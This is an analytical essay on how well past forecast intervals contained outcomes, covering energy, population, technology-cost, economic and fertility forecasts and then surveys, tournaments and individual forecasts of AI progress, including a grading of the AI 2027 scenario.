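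The agency's published scenarios did much worse than the empirical intervals. The range from the lowest to the highest scenario contained only about 14% of outcomes. The agency doesn't attach a probability to that range, and each scenario usually changes only one or two assumptions, so the range wasn't meant as an 80% interval. Kaack and colleagues also tried a more generous reading, treating the distance from the reference case to the farthest scenario as only one standard deviation. The best empirical method still scored significantly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption.

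Adding more scenarios doesn't solve the problem if they share the same assumptions. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Many such models assumed a minimum possible cost, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

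In the energy data, the size of past errors was a better guide to future errors than their direction. Correcting for bias, by lowering projections if past ones were usually too high, made the central projection worse for all but two quantities, coal production and residential energy use. For example, the agency overestimated coal prices for a long period and then underestimated them for another, so a correction learned from the first period would have made the errors in the second larger.

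The test had only 5 to 11 outcomes for each quantity at the main horizons, and the significance tests treated overlapping forecasts as independent. Even so, the scenarios covered so few outcomes that the case against using them as intervals is strong. The ranking of the four empirical methods is less certain, because several scored almost the same.

### Widening the forecaster's own range

Empirical intervals have the same width for every forecast of a quantity at a given horizon, even if the forecaster knows that a particular forecast is unusually hard. Shlyakhter and Kammen (1993) proposed widening the forecaster's own range instead, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*. They multiply the distance from the central value to each end by an inflation factor, estimated from how badly earlier ranges failed.

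They measure each past error in units of the forecaster's stated standard deviation and call the result x. If the stated standard deviations were right, x would follow a standard bell curve and be larger than 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time. Now suppose that the true standard deviation is t times the stated one, and that t varies unpredictably from one forecast to the next. The distribution of x is then a weighted average of bell curves of different widths:

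p(x) = ∫ (1/(t√(2π))) exp(−x²/(2t²)) f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the distribution of t. Shlyakhter and Kammen assume that forecasters are never too cautious, so t is at least 1. Above 1 they give it the right half of a bell curve with spread u:

f(t) = (2/(u√(2π))) exp(−(t − 1)²/(2u²))

If u is zero, every stated standard deviation is correct and x follows the ordinary bell curve. If u is larger, big errors become much more common. For a big error x, a small t is unlikely to produce it, which is the factor exp(−x²/(2t²)). A big t is itself unlikely, by a factor of roughly exp(−t²/(2u²)). The product of the two is largest when t² = u|x|, where it equals

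exp(−|x|/u)

The probability of a large error therefore falls exponentially with its size, whereas under a bell curve it falls exponentially with the square of its size. An error of more than five standard deviations has a probability of about 2% with u = 1, compared with less than one in a million under a bell curve.

To estimate u for population, they compared the UN's 1972 projections for 1985 with later figures for 133 countries and found a value of about 3. This means the true standard deviation was on average about 3.4 times the stated one, and stated 95% intervals would contain the outcome only about 52% of the time. Those intervals would have to be 4.1 times as wide to contain 95% of outcomes. Under the same distribution, an 80% interval would have to be about 3.3 times as wide to contain 80%.

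Shlyakhter and Kammen applied the factor of 4.1 to a later UN projection of France's population in 2005. The UN's central figure was 58.86 million, with a range of about 58.0 to 59.65 million, which the factor widened to 55.2 to 62.1 million. Keilman gives the revised French count for 2003 as 60.1 million, which was already above the UN's high figure for 2005. The count and the projection both exclude the overseas departments. The population would have had to grow by another two million in about two years to exceed the widened interval, far faster than it was growing. The widened interval therefore contained the 2005 population when the UN's range did not, but one success is weak evidence that 4.1 is the right factor.

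The factor depends heavily on which countries the calculation includes. Shlyakhter and Kammen started with 164 countries and excluded 31 whose errors were at least 10 stated standard deviations, and in one case about 300. They attributed these errors to unexpected migration, often by war refugees, and to unreliable censuses and politically motivated reporting. A forecaster in 1972 could not have known which countries to exclude. Intervals wide enough to cover 95% of the remaining 133 countries would have missed all 31 excluded ones, and so would have covered about 77% of the full 164.

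Shlyakhter and Kammen also had to choose a probability for the UN's low–high ranges. They assumed that each range in the 1972 projections was meant to have a 68% chance of containing the true value, which makes the distance from the centre to either end one standard deviation. For the newer French projection, they assumed 95%, to allow for what they hoped was an improvement in forecasting.

In the 1972 data, 95% of outcomes for the 133 countries fell within about 8.2 times the distance from the central projection to the end of the range. If the newer ranges were no better than the old ones, the same factor would apply, and the French interval would run from 51.5 to 65.3 million. The factor of 4.1 gives an interval half as wide, but it applies only if the newer ranges are about twice as good.

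Energy forecasts gave a similar result to population forecasts. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) examined forecasts for more than 170 parts of the US energy sector and found that a bell curve gave the wrong frequency of extreme outcomes. Kaack and colleagues' bell curves did well, but they scored the whole distribution with a measure that depends little on rare extremes, and had too few outcomes to observe many extremes. A bell curve may therefore be good enough for an 80% interval but make a 99% interval too narrow. Turning an 80% interval into a 95% interval requires making it 1.5 times as wide under a bell curve, but 1.9 times as wide with u = 3.

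A single factor for all horizons may also be wrong. *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025) sets a separate factor for each horizon from 1 to 19 years. It forecasts held-back data and adjusts each factor until the intervals contain about the stated share of outcomes. The factor generally rose with the horizon, but the 19-year factor is based on only two years of errors.

### Costs that follow a trend

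Someone extrapolating a trend can calculate how fast the errors should grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. Farmer and Lafond did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) for technologies whose costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed trend μ plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so a year of unusually slow progress leaves the cost higher in every later year than it would otherwise have been.

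The forecaster doesn't know μ. They estimate it as the average change over the last m years, written μ̂, and extend it h years ahead. The error in the forecast is then

h(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next h shocks

The estimated trend is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is σ²/m. An error in the trend repeats every year of the forecast, which multiplies its variance by h² and gives σ²h²/m. The future shocks add σ²h. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the total variance is

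σ²(h + h²/m)

Suppose σ is 0.15, which is about right for solar panels, and the forecaster has 10 years of data and is forecasting 10 years ahead. The variance is 0.0225 × 20, or 0.45, and the standard deviation is 0.67. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, or 0.86 in logarithms, so it runs from the central forecast divided by 2.4 to that forecast multiplied by 2.4. If the forecaster knew the true trend, the factor would be only 1.8. The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same 10 years, which raises the factor from 2.4 to about 2.5.

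The two sources of error are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that, most of the uncertainty comes from the trend. The table gives the factor for an 80% interval with 10 years of data. The last column includes a correction that Farmer and Lafond found necessary.

| Years ahead | Trend known | Trend estimated | Trend estimated, shocks correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
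| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.4 |

They tested the formula by hindcasting the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. This is probably because shocks are correlated over time, so one year of slow progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this correlation, and setting it to 0.63 brought the predicted errors close to the actual ones.

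They chose that value to match the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. Their direct estimate of the parameter from the cost data was only about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. It is more impressive that one value worked across nearly all 20 horizons. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports an equally close match between predicted and actual errors for a version based on Wright's law, in about 6,000 hindcasts.

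The choice of technologies may have made the results look better. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster partway through the period would not have known which trends would last. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results changed little when they removed various technologies, but the database includes only technologies that attracted enough attention for someone to record their costs.

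Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The fitted line gives a σ of about 0.10 for a technology whose costs fall by 10% a year and 0.40 for one whose costs fall by 39%. With 10 years of data, the 80% interval for the faster technology's cost in 10 years would run from about a tenth of the central forecast to about 10 times it, even before correcting for correlated shocks.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They had 33 years of past price changes, so the trend was less uncertain than in the table. Their figures imply a central forecast of about $0.15 per watt for 2030, in 2013 dollars, and an 80% interval from $0.04 to $0.56. They gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

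### Economic forecasts up to 50 years ahead

Economists have longer records than most forecasters, so they can test intervals at horizons of several decades. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series from up to 18 countries, most running from the 1870s to 2020. They fitted six statistical models to the data available at each date and forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They took the interval widths from the fitted models, as in the Farmer–Lafond formula, rather than from a separate collection of past errors.

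The intervals are set at 68% because there were too few separate periods to test the tails. The table shows the median coverage for three of the models. A "fixed average" model treats each year as an independent draw around a constant level. A "gradual return" model lets the quantity stay high or low for a while before it drifts back, and a random walk has no tendency to return.

| Quantities and model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
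|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates, inflation and share returns | | | |
| Fixed average | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Gradual return | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Interest rates, exchange rates and investment share | | | |
| Fixed average | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Gradual return | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% |

At 10 years, 68% intervals contained the outcome close to 68% of the time if the model suited the quantity, but could contain it far too seldom or far too often if it didn't. For interest rates, 68% intervals from a model that assumes variation around a fixed average would have contained the outcome 13% of the time. For economic growth, 68% intervals from a random-walk model would have contained it 95% of the time, but they would typically have been 6.6 times as wide as those from a fixed-average model, with an interval score about three times as bad.

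At longer horizons, coverage varies widely around the median. The random walk's median coverage for interest rates and similar quantities at 25 years is 72%, which looks good, but the middle half of the series ranged from 39% to 84%. Lunsford and West conclude that some models are reasonably calibrated at 10 and 25 years but none is at 50. Each series contains only about two separate 50-year test periods, so Lunsford and West could hardly have detected good calibration at that horizon even if a model had it. The series are also not fully independent, because the countries lived through the same world wars and depressions.

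Better coverage did not always improve the interval score. For growth rates and similar quantities at 10 years, the fixed-average and gradual-return models scored about the same, although their coverage was 50% and 70% respectively. The fixed-average model's narrower intervals made up for its extra misses, which were presumably mostly small. For interest rates and similar quantities, the random walk's wider intervals did improve the score, which was about half that of the fixed-average model (lower is better).

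### Recalibrating a fertility forecast

Forecasters can also use past errors to correct an existing model's intervals. *Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors* (Duerst, Schöley and colleagues, 2024) does this for Finland's fertility rate, which fell to a record low of 1.26 children per woman in 2023. Their model assumes that women will stop postponing births to later ages by 2050, which raises fertility because fewer births are delayed. It simulates 5,000 possible paths to 2070.

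They ran the same model from past dates for Finland, Sweden and Norway and recorded its errors at each horizon. There were too few long-range errors to use directly, so they fitted a smooth distribution that could be asymmetric and whose width could grow with the horizon but never shrink. They then adjusted the 5,000 paths so that the spread in each future year matched that distribution. A path at the 90% quantile of the original simulations moved to the 90% quantile of the new distribution. This keeps whole paths, which pension planners need to follow the population from one year to the next.

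Duerst and colleagues tested the 80% intervals on forecasts of up to 47 years, using data from the same three countries and Denmark. They also tested a simpler model that holds fertility at its latest level.

| Model | Coverage of 80% intervals | Average width, children per woman | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| Recalibrated | 75% | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Fertility held at its latest level | 70% | 0.48 | 0.87 |

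The recalibrated intervals were narrower on average but contained far more of the outcomes, because the original ones were much too narrow in the early years and then widened too quickly. The original intervals were also too high, since the model had usually overestimated fertility. Multiplying their widths by a constant would have raised the coverage, but it would have made the late intervals even wider and left them all centred too high.

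Correcting for bias helped here, whereas for US energy it usually made the forecasts worse. The fertility model's forecasts will be consistently too high if they include a recovery that doesn't come, and Duerst and colleagues expected this bias to continue. Their correction lowered the central forecast for 2070 from 1.56 to 1.44 children per woman. If Finnish women stop postponing births and fertility recovers as the model projected, the correction will have made the forecast worse. A forecaster who corrects for bias should be able to explain what causes it and why that cause will last.

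The 75% coverage probably makes the method look better than it is. For Finland and Sweden, the errors used to recalibrate the model came from forecasts for 1974–2020 and 1975–2021, while the test forecasts covered 1976–2022, almost the same years. Denmark was the only country not used in the recalibration, but it may not be an independent test either, because the Nordic countries' fertility rates have often risen and fallen together.

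Intervals with good average coverage can still fail for a group of cases. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) tested BayesTFR, the software for the UN's fertility model, by starting fertility level. BayesTFR's 80% intervals did well at long horizons for countries that started at or above 2.1 children per woman. For those that started between 1.5 and 2.1, coverage fell to about 63% in the last five years, and the forecasts were too high.

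### When future errors differ from past ones

All these methods assume that the next error will come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If it does, the interval has the right coverage even when the forecaster doesn't know why the earlier forecasts failed. But forecasters change their methods, and the world can become easier or harder to predict. Many of the agency's projections missed the rapid growth in US oil production, which caused a run of large errors. Intervals based only on earlier errors would have been too narrow.

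One response is to give more weight to recent errors. Kaack and colleagues tried this by giving more weight to periods that resembled the present and by looking for breaks in the record, but it improved the results only in some cases. They suspect it would work better with more data. With about 30 years of forecasts, discarding the less relevant errors leaves very few to estimate a width from.

Some evidence suggests that old data remain useful for forecasting technology costs. Farmer and Lafond found that their forecasts improved as they used more years of history, up to 16 years, the longest history available for enough of their series. The improvement was about as large as it would be if the trends were stable. Some of the 53 technologies had sudden changes of trend, and the resulting errors are included in the record used to set the interval's width. An interval built this way allows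 for changes about as large and as frequent as those in the past, but not for a change unlike any of them.

A forecaster with no record of past errors has to use errors from other cases. Duerst and colleagues used errors from Sweden and Norway, and Farmer and Lafond pooled dozens of technologies because most had only 10 to 25 years of data. The width of the interval then depends on which cases the forecaster chooses as a reference class. Shlyakhter and Kammen found a u of about 1 for measurements of physical constants, compared with 3 for population forecasts. A forecaster about as overconfident as the physicists should make a 95% interval 1.9 times as wide, and one about as overconfident as the population forecasters should make it 4.1 times as wide.

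## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Earlier forecasts about AI are the closest reference class for new ones. People have published them since 1950, and some of the milestones they named have now been reached. Most of the outcomes known so far concern test scores and single abilities, usually a few years after the forecast, so they are only indirect evidence about the date of transformative AI.

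### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would pass for human in conversation about 30% of the time. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, hoped to make significant advances in one summer. The conference is one of five cases that Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

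*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for AI about as capable as a person. These dates were often 50 years apart. About a third of the forecasters expected such AI 16 to 25 years after they were writing. There was less support for the popular joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

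By 2012, 15 of the predicted dates for human-level AI had passed without it being achieved. The failed predictions had been made about as far in advance as the others, and Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer forecasts probably had the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only fairly short-range predictions could have failed by 2012, which excludes, for example, one made in 1970 for 2050.

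Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical dates. Grace (2016) explained the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both men agreed. They had thought a spreadsheet column recorded whether the person making a prediction was an expert, when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of the predictions by people working on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

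The Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish a date, so the early record can't show how biased a careful forecaster would have been. The record also provides little evidence about interval width, because Armstrong replaced every range with its midpoint.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A better test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants forecast questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 were superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) and 89 were experts. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

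The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four were about AI performance on MATH (a set of competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects), QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to each outcome.

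| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute published these probabilities but not how often results fell within the forecasters' ranges, which we can roughly estimate from the probabilities. If each one is the chance of a result at least this good, three of the four results fell outside the superforecasters' 80% intervals and one fell outside the experts'. For a calibrated group, an average of 0.8 results in four would fall outside.

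By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions in their own fields, they were about as accurate as the superforecasters. A rule such as "technology moves faster than forecasters think" would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate ones worse, while wider intervals would have improved both.

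Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they didn't beat either of two mechanical methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute thinks those methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The no-change method must have done badly on the AI tests. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method and none that it beat the extended trend.

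In this tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-range questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of the long-term risks, so looking for the most accurate short-range forecasters would not have much narrowed the choice of whose long-range interval to trust. The next set of questions closes in 2030 and will test the groups' beliefs about AGI. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

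Forecasters with more recent information still overestimated some measures of AI progress and underestimated others over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of predictions for 2025 run by the website AI Digest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, respondents expected a top score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue.

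### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers have answered the longest-running set of forecasting questions about AI progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 2016 survey in which 352 people who had published at two leading conferences forecast when 32 specific milestones would become feasible. For each milestone, half of them named the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The 10% and 90% years form an 80% interval.

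Levermore (2023) checked the milestones in February 2023. The survey had defined a task as feasible if a top laboratory could do it within a year of trying, so he counted only forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 milestones had been met, while the researchers had expected about 9. The table shows the researchers' median answers for a few of the milestones.

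| Milestone | 10% chance, years after 2016 | 50% | 90% | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Write good Python code | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 5 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Win at the video game Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | No |

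The total was about right because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Of the eight milestones given at least an even chance of arriving by then, four had arrived. Three of the four that hadn't were games, and the other was folding laundry. Six milestones given less than an even chance had also arrived, mostly in language and coding.

Levermore also tested whether the dates as a whole were too early or too late. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. It would have been 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. When he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score was 0.31, so the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. His judgments about which milestones had been met are debatable, and he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7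 to 15. Only one of the 80% intervals had ended, so he could test the probabilities at a single date but not how often the intervals contained the actual dates.

Researchers have since made a much larger error in forecasting progress in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and added some new tasks. One was to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Researchers expected this to take the longest of the 39 tasks, with a 50% chance by about 2050, 27 years after the survey.

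It took about three years. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). On a strict reading, Alpöge's involvement might break the condition about human input. Even if a fully autonomous solution took until 2030, it would come in about a quarter of the expected time.

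Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how hard breakthroughs are to predict. They distinguished "grind", or progress that more work and money can produce, from insight, and asked how anyone could estimate when the hypothesis would be solved. Its age suggested only that a proof was not close. They rightly thought that forecasts that depend on insight need much wider error bars.

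The 2016 interval for the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, ran from 2031 to 2071. It missed too, since AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can presumably match the best undergraduates. The Angry Birds forecast missed in the other direction, at least on a plain reading of the dates. Researchers had given a 90% chance of success within six years, but after six and a half years Levermore judged that AI hadn't succeeded.

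#### Dates that depend on the question

The researchers also estimated when machines would reach two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions cover what is feasible, whether or not employers have adopted it.

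| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 2023 median forecasts for automating all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, although the two milestones sound nearly identical, since an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ so much. People who answered about occupations had first thought about specific jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that no major disruption would hold science back.

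Wording made a large difference even for a single milestone. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the researchers to give dates for set probabilities and the other half to give probabilities for set dates. The median forecast was 2040 (17 years away) in the first group and 2057 (34 years away) in the second. Because the assignment was random, differences of opinion between the groups can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and gave the two equal weight.

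The effect varies by milestone. Levermore looked at ten of the 2016 milestones and found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two. But for AI that can do everything, a researcher who gives an 80% interval after hearing only one version of the question leaves out a source of error that amounts to 17 years at the median.

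### Testing a forecast before the answer is known

Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI against the outcome, but anyone can check whether its author changes it in a sensible way. Let p₀ be the probability a forecaster gives today to arrival by some fixed date, and p₁ the probability they will give next year. For a calibrated forecaster,

E[p₁ | what is known today] = p₀

A forecaster who says 20% today but expects to say 30% next year already has a reason to say 30%. The direction of future changes should therefore be unpredictable. If a forecaster's dates move earlier every year, the forecasts were probably too late from the start.

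The rule applies to probabilities, but a median date moves later with each year that passes without transformative AI, because the forecaster drops the probability placed on that year. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2029, Ord should drop the 10% he gave to earlier dates, and his median will move to what is now his 55% quantile. He can expect small delays like this, and the chance that transformative AI arrives in the meantime balances them.

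Calibration limits how often a forecaster's median can move outside an earlier 80% interval, just as it limits how often the forecast chance of a population peak can rise from 30% to 80%. If the median moves below the interval's lower end, the forecast chance of arrival before that lower-end date has risen from 10% to at least 50%. For a calibrated forecaster, this can happen at most one time in five. The same limit applies to moves above the upper end.

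Those are upper limits, and the usual frequency is far lower. If the forecast is a bell curve and new evidence removes a quarter of its variance, the median moves outside the old 80% interval about 1% of the time. If the evidence removes half the variance, this happens about 7% of the time. A forecaster whose median repeatedly moves outside their earlier intervals has been making those intervals too narrow.

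Frequent swings can also reveal a problem when every median stays inside. From the first forecast until the answer is known, the squared changes in a calibrated probability add up on average to

p₀(1 − p₀)

If a forecast starts at 50% and is updated rationally, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.25 on average, which is enough for about six moves of 20 percentage points. Someone who moves that far every few months for a decade is overreacting to news.

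Changes in the date should also match the shrinking of the interval. If T is the arrival date, then

Var(T) = E[Var(T | new evidence)] + Var(E[T | new evidence])

so the variance that remains should fall, on average, by exactly the variance of the changes in the mean. It doesn't have to fall every time. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, said its uncertainty should shrink as data arrive but could easily grow if AI looks further away, because the possible dates then spread over more years.

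#### The researchers' surveys

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' median forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The new date is well within the 2022 range, whose 10% quantile was 2029, but the move is large for one year. If the early half of the 2022 forecast followed a bell curve, 13 years is about 0.54 standard deviations. Researchers who learned at an even pace until 2060 would typically move their median by 0.16 standard deviations in a year, less than a third as much.

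The change looks ordinary over the full seven years. The median barely moved between 2016 and 2022, so the total shift was 14 years. By the same calculation, that is 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 at an even pace. Researchers seem to have learned most of what they learned about AI in that period in a single year, the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The surveys give little reason to think the 2016 interval was too narrow, but it was already very wide.

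The surveys are also a weak test of how forecasters revise their views, because different people answered each time. Grace and colleagues contacted researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but respondents from the original two had similar opinions to the rest. In 2019 another team resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. These respondents' median forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), though with so few people the change could easily be chance. If the change was real, they moved to later dates shortly before opinion swung toward earlier ones.

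Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecasts for the 32 milestones included in both moved one year earlier on average. Twenty-one moved earlier and eleven moved later. The forecast for machines that can do everything changed much more, even though the researchers had seen the same news.

#### Individual forecasters

Changes in a single person's forecast are easier to interpret. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland regularly publish forecasts of when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both moved their forecasts later during 2025. Then, in about three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

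Lifland's dates changed and then returned almost to where they started. In April 2025 his median had been 2030 for a similar but slightly more demanding milestone. A reversal isn't in itself evidence of bad calibration, because a calibrated forecaster's next change is as likely to reverse the last one as to continue it. These changes of one or two years also left the forecasts far short of the late end of Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AGI, which is after 2050.

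The size of a change in the median can still help estimate how wide a forecast interval should be. When Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, it was a little under four years away. If he learned at an even pace, he would learn about 6.5% of what there was to learn in three months, and his median would typically move by a quarter of his forecast's standard deviation. It moved by about 1.35 years. If that change was typical, the standard deviation is about 5.3 years, and an 80% interval would extend nearly seven years on each side of the median. There are less than four years on the early side, so most of the width has to be on the late side.

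One change is a poor basis for such an estimate. The group's next change was much smaller, with its dates moving only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Averaging the two changes would give a narrower interval, but it would still extend several years on the late side.

Part of the earlier change came from a new judgement about what the milestone requires. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at a stated success rate. This length had been growing faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. But Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because one new model had impressed him. Forecast intervals should allow for such changes of mind as well as surprises in the data.

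Some of the movement is noise in how people report their beliefs. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely at his numbers and withdrew the statement. He wrote that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

In 2025, the Metaculus crowd's median date for AGI also moved later. So did the forecaster Peter Wildeford's, though the writer Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. In the first four months of 2026, nearly all the well-known forecasters who published new dates moved them earlier. They were reacting to the same models and measurements, so a dozen people changing their dates together is closer to one observation than to twelve. In 2023 and 2024, dates had also mostly moved earlier, so there have been three swings in alternating directions, which is no sign of a lasting bias towards early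 or late dates.

Metaculus's median is less suitable for this test because it can also change when different users take part. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* examines the site's forecasts on AI questions that have answers, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 about numbers or dates, and finds that the crowd clearly beat naive baselines on both types. But beating a baseline is much easier than giving calibrated 80% intervals, and these questions had to be short-range to have answers already.

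### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities it had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By mid-2026, the group put the figure at 70–90%.

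Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error.

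Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up. AI agents struggled to find everyday users but became important to programmers. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of rivals, while the authors thought the real gap was two months at most. The account of mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government had merged the country's main AI projects, which had not happened as far as the authors knew.

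The 65% figure comes from averaging within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The lowest category-based figure was 58%. A milestone that the scenario placed 23 months after publication would take 27 months at 84% of the scenario's pace and 40 months at 58%, so the averaging method alone can shift the date by more than a year.

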